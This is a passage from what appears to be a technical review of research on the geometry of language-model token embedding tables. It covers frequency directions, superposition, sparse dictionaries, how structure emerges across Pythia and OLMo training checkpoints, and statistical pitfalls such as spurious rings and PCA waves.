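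Measurements on newer models also point to a large and slowly declining bulk. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) examined the unembedding matrices of Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, which have some dominant directions but are far from low-rank. At the end of training, the first 512 principal components explained between 26% and 41% of the variance. A flat spectrum would give 25% for Pythia-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, and 12.5% for the other two, which have 4,096. Pythia-1B needed roughly 1,360 to 1,660 components to match a more flexible method that explained 86% of the variance, compared with about 1,760 for a flat spectrum.

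### The mean row, leading spaces and position vectors

Before centring, the first right singular vector of GPT-2's embedding table points almost exactly along the mean row, and every token's coordinate along it has the same sign. He et al. found the same alignment in the final unembedding matrices of their three larger models, with a cosine close to 1. Adam's larger steps for rare tokens probably explain much of the mean row's shift away from zero.

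GPT-2's tokens form two clusters along the second and third singular vectors, one of tokens that begin with a space and one of tokens that do not. For example, GPT-2 has separate tokens for "dog" with and without a leading space. The distinction matters because the model must predict at every step whether the next token starts a new word or continues the current one. It also divides the whole vocabulary, so even a small shift per token would pass the detection threshold. The distinction is very likely a learned feature, but it concerns word boundaries more than meaning.

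GPT-2 also learns a vector for each of the 1,024 positions in its input and adds it to the token's vector. These position vectors vary mainly in a distinct group of columns and are nearly zero in the rest. In the same group of columns, the token vectors tend to have a large mean and a small variance. The small variance makes sense because it helps later layers read the position, but the large mean is harder to explain, since a constant carries no information about the token or the position. Adam can explain why the token table is shifted, but it doesn't obviously explain why the shift is concentrated in these columns. The overlap with the position columns can't explain long mean rows in general, because Pythia has no position vectors and encodes position inside its attention layers.

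Several simple properties of GPT-2's token vectors also vary with token frequency. Common tokens have shorter vectors on average, and Bernas and colleagues cite earlier reports of this. The coordinate along the mean row is also related to frequency, partly because a larger coordinate makes a vector longer. Column 138 has higher values for common tokens. GPT-2 multiplies this column by an unusually large learned factor before many of its feed-forward layers. Each such factor acts on a single column, which is a reason to expect GPT-2 to favour particular columns.

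### A direction that predicts token frequency

Principal components give a more systematic way to look for frequency. The method regresses each component's coordinates on log₁₀(count + 1), where the count is how often a token occurs in some corpus. It keeps the components with a p-value of at most 0.05/d and combines them in one regression to form a single direction. In 20 models with 10 million to 70 billion parameters (18 open-weight models and two small ones trained on Shakespeare), the tokens' coordinates along this direction typically have a correlation of about 0.9 with log frequency, in both input and output tables.

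With so many components, some correlation would arise by chance. Regressing any quantity on k random components over V tokens gives an average R² (the share of variance explained) of about k/V. The following table shows this chance level if the regression used every component.

| Table | Columns | Tokens | Chance R² | Chance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 50,257 | 1.5% | 0.12 |
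| Llama-2-70B | 8,192 | 32,000 | 26% | 0.51 |
| Character model with nanoGPT's default settings | 384 | 65 | 100% | 1 |

A correlation of 0.9 means an R² of 81%, far above GPT-2's chance level. Selecting the best components can inflate a fit, but a subset can never explain more than the full set, so selection can't raise that chance level above 1.5%. The strict p-value makes a chance result even less likely. At least 95% of the time, a random table would have no component that passes. This protection is essential for the character models because they have more columns than tokens. In these models, a component needs a correlation of about 0.46 to pass, and a random table would produce such a component less than 1% of the time.

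The correlation shows that frequency is easy to read from the table, but not that it accounts for a large part of the spectrum. Let y be the centred log frequencies, scaled to length 1. The regression direction and its fit are

$$\beta = \sum_i \frac{u_i \cdot y}{s_i}\,v_i, \qquad R^2 = \sum_i (u_i \cdot y)^2 .$$

R² does not depend on the singular values. If a component is ten times smaller, its coefficient is ten times larger, so the frequency direction could consist mostly of small components.

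Steering GPT-2's smallest version along the frequency direction took large changes to its final hidden state, which suggests that tokens do not differ much along that direction. The test added a multiple of the direction to the hidden state just before the unembedding matrix. In one case, pushing towards rare tokens changed the predicted word from "Paris" to "Cologne", and pushing towards frequent tokens changed it to "London". The multiple typically had to exceed 1,000 before the model output only the most or least frequent tokens, while multiples of 100 or less were often enough for unrelated features. The test covered only one small model, so the evidence is limited.

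*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) derives nearly the same vector in reverse, by solving for the hidden state that would make a model predict every token at its overall frequency in the corpus. The least-squares solution is the formula for β applied to the uncentred unembedding matrix. The formula divides by the singular values, so directions at the bottom of the spectrum can be prominent in this vector even if they are only weakly related to frequency. In models ranging from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Llama-3.1-8B, removing directions at the edge of the spectrum made common tokens less dominant and improved the vectors that the models produce for whole texts.

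### What the frequency direction measures

The token counts for the 18 open-weight models came from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and not from each model's own training text. Errors in the counts would usually lower the correlation, and the correlations were weakest for CodeGemma, whose training data contain far more code than OpenWebText. But a substitute corpus can also raise the correlation. OpenWebText excludes non-English web pages, so many tokens from other languages in a multilingual vocabulary have counts near zero. A direction that separated English from other languages would then look like a frequency direction.

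Only the two Shakespeare models were tested with true counts, and they gave the highest correlation. But their vocabularies have only about 65 characters each, so they are weak evidence about a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Pythia and OLMo would allow a much better test, because their developers published the training data. The test should also measure the correlation within groups of similar tokens, such as English nouns that begin with a space. Otherwise, most of the correlation could come from differences between languages, scripts and types of token.

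We have good reason to expect a real frequency direction in an output table, because GPT-2 has no separate parameter for how common each token is. The dot products between its hidden states and the token embeddings have to supply this information. The model gets a sensible default prediction if $\bar h \cdot e_t$ is roughly equal to the log frequency of token t, where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state and $e_t$ is the token's embedding. This argument doesn't apply to a separate input table, where the correlation is sometimes even higher. The direction in an input table may partly reflect how many updates each token has received, since tokens that hardly ever occurred in training would stay near their random starting values while common tokens would move away from them.

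Evidence from hidden states suggests that models do use frequency. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studies outlier dimensions, single coordinates with extreme values in a model's hidden states. Setting these coordinates to zero changed the relationship between how often a token occurs in text and how often the model predicts it. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions favoured frequent tokens. This paper also estimates frequency from a substitute corpus, WikiText-103, for most models. Its results make it more plausible that single columns such as GPT-2's column 138 play a role, but the paper does not test the direction built from principal components.

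### More features than dimensions

Principal component analysis of d-dimensional embeddings returns at most d perpendicular directions, but a model can store many more than d features if each token has only a few of them. In this arrangement, called superposition, the features' directions are only nearly perpendicular, so there is some interference between them.

For example, suppose an embedding table the same shape as GPT-2's stores 10,000 features, each with a random direction of length 1. Each token has about 20 features, and its vector is the sum of their directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. Projecting a token onto the direction of a feature it has gives 1, with a typical error of √(20/768), or 0.16, from its other features. The signal is about six times as large as the error. If every token had all 10,000 features, with positive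 or negative signs, the error would be 3.6, more than three times as large as the signal.

The spectrum of this table would barely reveal the features. Its participation ratio would be about

$$\frac{d}{1 + d/10{,}000 + d/V} = 703,$$

compared with 756 for random numbers. Every principal component would mix thousands of features, and none would stand for a single one. The table would have a high effective rank and a nearly flat spectrum, yet someone who knew the feature directions could read each token's properties from it.

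The result was very different in the five-factor experiment, where learning lowered the effective rank because the few features applied to every token and fitted easily into the available dimensions. In a natural vocabulary, most features apply to few tokens, such as being a month or a Korean syllable. A model that learns thousands of such features need not end up with a low effective rank. A spectrum with a few outliers above a large bulk could mean that the model has some features shared by much of the vocabulary and many others in superposition.

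### Sparse dictionaries for token vectors

Dictionary learning is designed to find features in superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes it as a way to explain dense vectors as sparse combinations of unknown feature vectors. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions and reconstructs each vector from a few of them. Unlike principal components, these directions need not be perpendicular and can far outnumber the dimensions.

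He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, trained sparse autoencoders on the unembedding rows of models including Qwen3.5, Gemma-4 and Ministral-3. The dictionary for Qwen3.5-2B has 65,536 directions, 32 times the model's width, and each token uses at most 256 of them. The researchers then tried to reconstruct 8,009 score differences between pairs of tokens, using six models.

| Method | Median relative error | Correct sign |
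|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 10.1% | 92.6% |
| Dictionary from k-means clustering | 36.4% | 83.9% |
| First 256 principal components | 75.4% | 77.8% |

The first 256 principal components miss much of what distinguishes one token from another. The comparison favours the sparse methods, though, because PCA uses the same 256 components for every token, while the sparse methods can use a different set of 256 dictionary directions for each one. The k-means dictionary also allows a different set for each token, and it closes about 60% of the gap in error. The rest of the improvement comes from learning better directions.

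A dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss important details. The reconstructed table for Gemma-4-E2B captured most of the variance in the rows but kept the model's top prediction in only 33% of cases, so small components evidently have a large effect on that model's predictions.

The dictionary can also split an ambiguous token's row into meaningful parts. "Bug" has one row in Qwen3.5-2B, but some of its features relate to insects and others to software, and the hidden state determines which features contribute to its score. For 20 ambiguous words, the contributions of eight features per sense identified the intended sense with 89.9% average accuracy, compared with 40.8% when the training labels were shuffled. The full hidden state reached 95.8%. Much of this information comes from the context, but the result shows that the dictionary's directions correspond to distinctions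 between senses.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, tested whether dictionary features of input embeddings affect what the model writes. They trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and looked for features that distinguish singular from plural nouns. Pythia had several plural features. One was strongest for people, such as "women" and "children", another for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third for words related to art, learning and religion. The two larger models each had one dominant plural feature.

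They then changed these features in sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees". Setting Gemma's main feature on a plural noun to its value for the singular form moved the model 56% of the way towards its usual preference for singular verbs. The opposite change moved it 26% of the way towards plural verbs. For Llama, the figures were 46% and 69%. This is strong evidence that the models use these directions, and neither a spectrum nor a list of top tokens could provide it.

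The variance explained by the autoencoders is much weaker evidence. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that autoencoders explained about as much variance in the hidden states of an untrained Pythia-70M as in those of the trained model. One possible reason is that the autoencoders memorise common tokens. If the frequency of the kth most common token is proportional to 1/k, the 8,192 most common tokens make up about 84% of a text. A dictionary with 8,192 features could give each of these tokens its own direction and reconstruct most of the text without learning any features shared between tokens.

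Nearly all the grammatical number features they found mark the plural, and they conclude that the models treat the singular as the default. Principal components could not show this asymmetry, because after centring, a feature with the values 0 and 1 differs only in scale from one with −1 and +1. However, the autoencoder might create the asymmetry itself. Its features are mostly positive, so if singular nouns outnumber plural ones, the average noun is close to the singular and marking the plural takes less total activation, whether the model itself uses 0 and 1 or −1 and +1.

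## Checkpoint studies: when structure appears in Pythia and OLMo

The published checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo let researchers track how the token embeddings of large models change during training and how much of their random initialization remains. The Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, and their checkpoints are most closely spaced in the first 512 steps.

### Comparing two lists of distances

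In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) examined 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares distances between items instead of their coordinates.

They first calculated the distance between the embeddings of every pair of words in a set, based on the rank correlation between the entries of the two vectors, which keeps a single oversized column from dominating. Cosine and Euclidean distances gave almost the same results for word meaning. They then took a second list of distances for the same pairs from outside the model. For meaning, this list came from human ratings such as SimLex-999, in which 500 people judged the similarity of 999 word pairs. For grammar, the distance was 0 if two words belonged to the same class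 and 1 if they did not. The classes were parts of speech, Wiktionary tags and the verb classes of VerbNet, an expert-made dictionary that groups verbs by the sentence patterns they allow.

The last step correlates the two lists with Kendall's τ, which compares two word pairs at a time. The lists agree if the same pair is further apart in both, and disagree if one pair is further apart in one list and the other pair in the other. τ is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for unrelated lists.

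With only two possible distances in the grammatical lists, τ cannot reach 1. If a fraction p of word pairs share a class and the embeddings separate the classes perfectly, the usual version of τ, which corrects for ties, is at most

$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)} .$$

That is 0.71 if half of all pairs share a class, but only 0.20 if 2% do. Embeddings can therefore separate verb classes well and still have a low correlation with VerbNet. The heights of the curves for different classifications are also not comparable, so changes in one curve over time are more informative.

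As a control, Papadimitriou and Prince made random classes the same sizes as the VerbNet classes. This shows how much correlation any grouping of words would produce. The control does not rule out word frequency as an explanation, because real classes, unlike random ones, can differ systematically in frequency.

### Meaning settles early

The correlation between Pythia's input embeddings and SimLex's ratings of word similarity came close to its final level within 10,000 steps, or 7% of training. OLMo-7B and the unembedding matrices gave similar results. By the end of training, Pythia's input embeddings matched ratings of similarity ("car" and "truck") much better than ratings of relatedness ("car" and "road"), with correlations of 0.56 and 0.21. For GloVe, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence counts, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. The two theories of language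 statistics would predict this difference, because related words appear near each other, which co-occurrence counts capture, whereas similar words can follow the same contexts, which matters more for predicting the next token.

In Pythia, the correlations with grammatical classes peaked at about 15% of training and then settled at a lower level. An exception was the correlation with a list that combined parts of speech with Wiktionary tags, which was the highest of the grammatical correlations but had no clear early peak. In OLMo-7B, the correlation with parts of speech rose steeply at about the same point in training but then kept rising.

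The decline may occur because the model partly loses an early, simple organisation. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) found that when every input in a synthetic dataset had its own label, the representations first clustered by shared attributes, then spread out until all were equally far apart. Yao and colleagues also found that the match between a language model's embeddings and next-token statistics peaked early and then declined. Unlike the synthetic inputs, many contexts in natural text share possible next tokens, so Pythia is unlikely to lose this structure completely.

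But τ can fall even if the grammatical structure does not change. In the six-token table, the correlation between Euclidean distances and grammatical number is 0.72. Making the animacy column three times longer lowers it to 0.03, although singular and plural are as far apart as before and a linear classifier could still separate them perfectly. Something similar may have happened in Pythia, where words of similar frequency rank moved closer together throughout training. The decline after 15% is therefore weak evidence that Pythia lost grammatical information.

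### Common words, rare words and the random start

Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most common words by frequency into ten groups of 100 and compared each group's distances at every checkpoint with its final distances. The 100 most common words converged much faster than the next 100, but common words changed more slowly per occurrence in the text.

The second result follows largely from how training works. If a word's frequency is proportional to 1/k, where k is its frequency rank, the most common word occurs about 180,000 times in each of Pythia's steps and the thousandth about 180 times, but each word's vector changes only once per step. Dividing a vector's movement by the word's occurrences would make the most common word look slower even if both vectors moved equally far. More frequent updates probably don't explain why common words converge faster, since nearly all of the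 1,000 words would be updated at every step. A more likely reason is that averaging over many more occurrences makes their updates less noisy. Grammatical words such as "the" also converged faster than words such as "cat", but they are more frequent too, and Papadimitriou and Prince say that their experiments cannot separate the two effects.

Only the top 100 words lost all correlation with their random starting vectors. The other groups kept some, even though all their words are common for a 50,000-token vocabulary. When the researchers grouped words by part of speech instead, the correlation between initial and final distances averaged more than 0.1 for nouns, verbs and other content words.

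Random vectors at Pythia-12B's width of 5,120 are almost equally far apart, with cosines that typically differ from zero by only 0.014. Differences this small can affect the final order of distances only if most pairs still have similar cosines after training. If the distributions are roughly normal, a τ of 0.1 between the initial and final distances means that the learned part of the cosines has a standard deviation of at most about 0.09. Training strongly changes the similarity of some pairs, such as "car" and "truck", but a typical pair of content words remains nearly as unrelated as two random vectors. Part of the bulk in the trained embedding table's spectrum may therefore come from the original random numbers.

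The traces depend on a separate input table. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that when a token is absent from a training step, only weight decay can change its input vector. With a decay coefficient of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0001, a token that never appeared in 143,000 steps would keep its initial direction and $e^{-1.43}$, or 24%, of its initial length. In an output table, every step pushes the vectors of absent tokens in similar directions. Gemma 3 uses one table for both input and output, and *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that the embeddings of its 99 deliberately unused tokens collapsed together instead of keeping separate random directions.

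Pythia's embeddings kept changing long after the SimLex correlation had levelled off. Between step 20,000 and the end of training, the largest decreases in distance were mostly between rare technical words and their inflected forms, such as "redshift" and "redshifts", or "qubit" and "qubits". The largest decrease was 0.476 and the largest increase was 0.176. Tests like SimLex consist mostly of everyday words, so they can miss this late learning, and the finding that meaning settles early applies mainly to everyday words.

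### One dictionary for 32 checkpoints

Distances show that a table has changed, but not which groups of tokens moved or in which directions. *Learning to Read Out* (He et al.) addresses this for the unembedding matrix by fitting one dictionary to every token's row at 32 checkpoints at once, after subtracting the mean row and equalising the overall scale. A separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint would number its features differently each time, and matching them afterwards is unreliable.

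In this dictionary, each token has a single list of feature strengths for the whole of training, while each feature has a separate direction and length at each checkpoint. The reconstructed row of token v at checkpoint t is roughly

$$\hat{x}_v^{(t)} = \sum_f z_{v,f}\, D_f^{(t)},$$

where $z_{v,f}$ is the strength of feature f in token v and $D_f^{(t)}$ is the feature's vector at that checkpoint. A threshold switches off weak contributions, so a feature can appear or disappear while keeping its number. The researchers fitted dictionaries of this kind to Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. The dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variance, with each row using about 1% to 2% of the features.

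To find when the table changed most, He and colleagues combined six measures, including changes in the features' lengths, rotations of their directions and turnover among the largest features. They calculated the total change in windows whose last step is about 3.2 times the first. In all three Pythia models, the combined score was highest for steps 512 to 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of training. This window contains far fewer steps than a late one, which would run from about step 45,000 to 143,000.

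All six measures could peak in the same window by chance. He and colleagues therefore shifted each measure in time by a random amount, which preserved its shape but broke its alignment with the others, and recalculated the score 200 times.

| Model | Selected window (steps) | p-value | Resamples that chose the same window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 512–1,600 | 0.005 | 370 of 400 |
| Pythia-1B | 512–1,600 | 0.005 | 283 of 400 |
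| Pythia-6.9B | 512–1,600 | 0.04 | 222 of 400 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9,000–28,000 | 0.12 | 399 of 400 |

The evidence is strong for the two smaller Pythia models and weaker for the largest, where nearly half the resamples of features gave a different window. OLMo-2-7B's window lies at a similar fraction of training, 1% to 3%, and almost every resample gave the same window, but the alignment of its six measures could easily be due to chance. The test does not rule out an early reorganisation in OLMo-2, whose embedding table grew more gradually and whose earliest checkpoint in the analysis is from step 150.

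The date also depends on what researchers measure. The ten largest directions of the centred Pythia tables moved most just before the window, between steps 128 and 512. Many features were longest even earlier, between steps 16 and 128, and shrank during the window. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features grew early and then shrank in this way, but only 0.02% did in a dictionary fitted to checkpoints from step 256 onwards. The growth and decay measured for a feature therefore depend partly on which checkpoints the researchers include.

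Sometimes an apparent change during training comes from a single faulty checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, combining hidden states from step 47,000 with the unembedding matrix from step 102,000 gave a loss of 2.50. With the matrix from step 116,000 the loss was 5.55, and with the one from step 130,000 it was 2.95. If the spectrum jumped at step 116,000, a researcher would need to check the neighbouring checkpoints before calling the jump a stage of learning.

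### Word categories in the unembedding matrix

To test for learned structure in the rows without relying on the dictionary, He and colleagues used 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each category, they trained a linear classifier on two thirds of the rows of Pythia-160M's centred table and tested it on the rest. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on members and its accuracy on non-members, so guessing gives 0.5.

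The median score rose from 0.499 at the start to 0.874 at the end. A category counted as detectable once its score stayed at 0.55 or higher and at least 0.05 above its starting value for three checkpoints. All 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. The timing was similar in Pythia-1B. These dates are earlier than the 10,000 steps for SimLex partly because the SimLex criterion is stricter, requiring a correlation near its final level.

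The controls in this test are much stronger than the random verb classes. The first control was a classifier that received only a token's frequency, length, row norm, leading space and general type, such as lowercase word or number. It predicted some categories well early on, but from step 512 the rows gave a higher median score. The second control replaced each category with random tokens matched on the same properties, and the third shuffled the category labels among tokens with similar properties. By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both the second and third controls, and by step 1,000 all of them did. So frequency, length and row norm do not explain most of the structure in Pythia-160M. He and colleagues did not run these controls on Pythia-1B.

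Some of the accuracy came from spelling variants. For 37% of the category members in the test set, the training set contained another form of the same word, such as "Dog" for "dog". Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split lowered the final median to 0.841 but hardly changed the early rise. With this split, one category, nouns for relations, stayed at chance throughout. Its 24 tokens came from only 14 words, so its accuracy under the original split depended entirely on the variants.

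### Principal components compared with the dictionary

He and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the same centred tables with principal components. Even when they recalculated 1,024 components at each checkpoint, the components explained less variance than the dictionary at every checkpoint of Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B. For Pythia-1B, the two methods need fairly similar storage. The components and the tokens' coordinates take up 52% as many numbers as the table at each checkpoint, and the dictionary's directions take up 49% as many as the 32 tables together, plus a little for the feature strengths. For Pythia-6.9B the figures are 27% and 65%, so the comparison favours the dictionary.

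A single subspace for all the checkpoints did much worse.

| Model | Share of variance if all directions were equal | Fixed subspace of rank 256 | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 33% | 41% | 92% |
| Pythia-1B | 12.5% | 23% | 86% |

The fixed subspaces explain only 8 to 10 percentage points more than 256 arbitrary directions would in a table with a flat spectrum. No single small set of principal directions accounts for the unembedding matrix throughout training, partly because the first checkpoints are almost random and have no preferred directions. The dictionary also has its usual advantage of using different directions for each token, and here it can vary them by checkpoint as well.

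The dictionary's 86% is probably not good evidence of many sparse features in superposition, because a dictionary this large can evidently reconstruct mostly random rows quite well. Each of the 32 checkpoints contributes equally to the total, and eight of them come from steps 0 to 64, before any WordNet category was detectable. Even if the dictionary reconstructed the other 24 perfectly, it would have to explain at least 44% of the variance in these eight to reach 86% overall. For Pythia-160M the minimum is 68%. Autoencoders similarly reconstructed the hidden states of an untrained Pythia-70M quite well.

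The comparison is reversed early in OLMo-2-7B's training. 1,024 principal components explained more variance from step 150 to step 3,000 than the dictionary does on average over all checkpoints. Just 512 components explained nearly all the variance at steps 150 and 1,000, compared with at most 41% at the end of training. Principal components work best when most of the variance lies in a limited number of directions, as it did in these early embedding tables.

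The effective rank of OLMo-2-7B's unembedding matrix must therefore have risen over the published checkpoints, whereas it falls when a few directions emerge from a random table with a flat spectrum. He and colleagues do not explain why the early tables are so concentrated. Small starting values could produce this pattern, as they did in the word2vec theory. The initial table may also have been unusual, which cannot be ruled out because the series starts at step 150.

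### Hidden states change in phases

Li and colleagues found a different sequence in hidden states. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 and calculated the effective rank of the last layer's hidden states at each passage's final token. The rank first collapsed while the learning rate was rising, then expanded by a factor of two to three, and later contracted. In OLMo-2-7B, it went through further expansions and contractions late in training. During the expansion, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data more closely. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, improved mostly during the contraction.

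These phases need not appear in the token tables. The spectrum of hidden states gives more weight to common kinds of context, while the spectrum of a token table weights each token equally. Hidden states also depend on every layer of the model. For example, a model that has learned only the overall token frequencies makes the same prediction in every context, so its final hidden states can be nearly identical while its unembedding matrix is still almost random. The repetitive text that Li and colleagues obtained from an early OLMo-2-7B checkpoint suggests that the model was in a similar state.

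He et al. observed directly that hidden states can contain information before the unembedding matrix can use it. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a linear classifier identified from the hidden state, with 93% accuracy, whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural. With the model's own unembedding matrix, the choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. By step 1,000, its accuracy had largely caught up with the classifier's. Dating the feature by the model's output would therefore place it later than its first appearance in the hidden states.

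Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small linear model with a softmax output. The contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the model had about as many dimensions as classes. In their theory, the features and the output weights have identical singular values at every step, so the phases would appear in both. But the proof assumes matched starting values and features that can be adjusted directly, and real transformers meet neither condition.

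The largest directions of the hidden states were also not the most useful. Removing the top ten from Pythia-1B changed its accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, from 83.8% to 84.9%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%, slightly below chance. This shows that changes in the largest values of a spectrum can have little to do with changes in a model's abilities, though Li and colleagues did not repeat the test on token embedding tables.

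### From dates to causes

Checkpoints are good evidence of the order in which properties appear within a training run. A property that is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next appeared between them, so the spacing between checkpoints determines how precisely we can date it. Pythia's checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart, which is close enough to establish that WordNet categories appeared before the embeddings of "redshift" and "redshifts" moved closer together.

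The cause is harder to identify because many things change together during training. Pythia's learning rate stopped rising at step 1,430, inside the window that He and colleagues identified. The Pythia models are also not fully independent evidence, since they all read the same data in the same order. Correlations over time are particularly weak evidence because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated. Li and colleagues report correlations of −0.64 to −0.89 between effective rank and SciQ accuracy across Pythia checkpoints, but they describe their findings as primarily correlational.

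He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters from the same starting values and on the same data. In three of them, only the learning rate of the unembedding matrix differed. The median feature reached its greatest length at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. The learning rate of this matrix therefore affects when its structure develops, but it has little effect on the final loss, which differed by at most 0.06. Matrices trained at higher rates also ended with less concentrated spectra.

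In the fourth model, the learning rate reached its maximum in half the usual number of steps, and the median peak stayed at step 64. He et al. conclude that the length of this warmup did not affect the timing on their grid of checkpoints, but the grid may have been too coarse to show an effect. When a learning rate rises steadily from zero, its running total grows with the square of the number of steps. A rate four times as high therefore reaches the same total in half the steps, which is the shift they observed. Halving the warmup only doubles the rate at each early step, which would move the peak from step 64 to about step 45, between the saved checkpoints at steps 32 and 64.

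## Tests that separate learned structure from artefacts

A pattern in the singular vectors of an embedding matrix can come from chance, the decomposition itself, a few unusual entries or token frequency. A pattern that the model did learn may still play no part in its predictions. Each possibility has its own test, and most of the tests need only the weights file.

### Seven random weekdays

After centring, the vectors for the seven days of the week have at most six principal components, so the two largest always hold at least a third of the variance. Even random vectors, plotted along those two components, appear as seven points scattered around a centre, which looks a little like a ring.

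The order of the points is better evidence. Seven points can be arranged around a centre in 720 orders, and two of these match the calendar, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, so a random plane has a 1 in 360 chance of showing the correct order. Six components form 15 planes, so checking them all gives about a 4% chance of finding a calendar ring in random vectors. Repeating the search with the day names in ten languages raises the chance of finding at least one ring to 34%.

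Searching the components of the whole vocabulary is much more likely to produce a false positive. GPT-2's 768 components form 294,528 planes, and the days would fall in the correct order in about 818 of them by chance. Longer lists reduce this risk. With twelve months, the chance of finding the correct order in any of the 55 planes of their own components is about one in 360,000.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged the hidden states for each day of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, then looked for the shortest closed route through the seven averages. They used distances in the full space, so they did not have to choose a plane. The route followed calendar order for every ring they fitted. The same calculation works on seven rows of an embedding matrix, where a computer can easily check all 360 routes.

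For labels without an order, the usual measure is the share of a component's variance that the label explains. In the five-factor experiment, a three-way label would explain about 0.5% of a component's variance by chance. The best of 120 random components would typically reach 2.5% and would exceed 3.6% only one time in 20. A researcher who reports the best component should therefore compare its share with 3.6%.

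A label explains a much larger share of a component's variance by chance when the group of tokens is small. For the seven days of the week, a label that separates the weekend from the other five days explains an average of 17% of the variance across the six components, so at least one component must reach that level.

### Waves from any smooth order

Principal component analysis produces wave-shaped components from almost any smooth sequence. Shinn's 2023 paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* showed this for signals that change gradually over time but need not repeat, like those neuroscientists record. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain that the method finds an efficient description of the data, and slow waves describe smooth signals efficiently. To illustrate how little the components determine, they also present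 three datasets with identical principal components: a plain cloud of points, a mixture of clusters, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

A random walk is the clearest case, because it has no pattern to discover. Each step adds a random vector to the current position. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk in many dimensions, the k-th component follows a cosine with k half-waves, and its share of the variance is

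$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2} .$$

In a random walk, the first principal component holds 61% of the variance and the second holds 15%. The number line that a model learns from ordinary addition has the same shares, and the match is exact for large tables. The squared distance between two points in a random walk grows in proportion to the number of steps between them, and in the addition statistics it grows in proportion to the difference between the two numbers. Distances determine the principal components, so principal component analysis cannot distinguish the two cases.

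The arch follows from the cosines. If the first component is cos θ, the second is

$$\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1,$$

so plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Ecologists and archaeologists have known this shape for decades as the arch or horseshoe. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), Diaconis, Goel and Holmes found two horseshoes, one for each party, in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They explain the shape with a model in which the members of a party lie on a straight line from left to right. If the distances between all members were accurate, the method would return the line. But they used a measure that levels off for members who are far apart, and this bends the line into a horseshoe.

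The waves that Karkada and colleagues derived for year tokens have the same origin. Years co-occur less the further apart they are, so distant years also look about equally far apart. The second component peaks in the middle of the range, and a researcher could mistake it for a feature that represents the nineteenth century. If a quadratic function of the first component fits the second almost perfectly, there is no reason to assume a second feature.

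The table below compares three sets of twelve vectors. The ring is the earlier example in which the co-occurrence excess halves with each month of separation.

| Twelve vectors | Variance of the first four components | Distance from last to first, relative to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, equally far apart | 9%, 9%, 9%, 9% | 1 |
| Random walk | 62%, 16%, 7%, 4% | 3.3 |
| Closed ring | 22%, 22%, 11%, 11% | 1 |

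In a closed ring, the principal components come in pairs with equal singular values and the last item is next to the first, neither of which is true of an open sequence. The distance from December to January is therefore a quick test of whether the months form a cycle or only a curved line.

Shuffling the year labels is a poor test for waves because it destroys the order of the years as well as the waves. A significant result therefore shows only that neighbouring years have similar vectors, which is still informative because random starting vectors have no such order. To test for further structure, one can replace the similarity of each pair of years with the average over all pairs the same number of years apart, then decompose the resulting smooth table. Kinks or fast alternations that appear in the original components but not in those of the smooth table need another explanation.

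Small misalignments can produce waves too. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each at a slightly different time. A neuron with a small time shift τ responds with approximately

$$z(t+\tau) \approx z(t) + \tau z'(t),$$

so a second component appears that follows the slope of the bell. It rises and then falls below zero like a wave, although every neuron has only a single bump. The columns of an embedding matrix could behave in the same way if each peaked at a slightly different year.

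Plots of training have this problem too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied the path of an image classifier's weights during training and found that the variances of the path's principal components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. A plot of an embedding matrix's path through its checkpoints could therefore show a smooth arch even if most of the updates were random.

### Clock arithmetic and atomic nuclei

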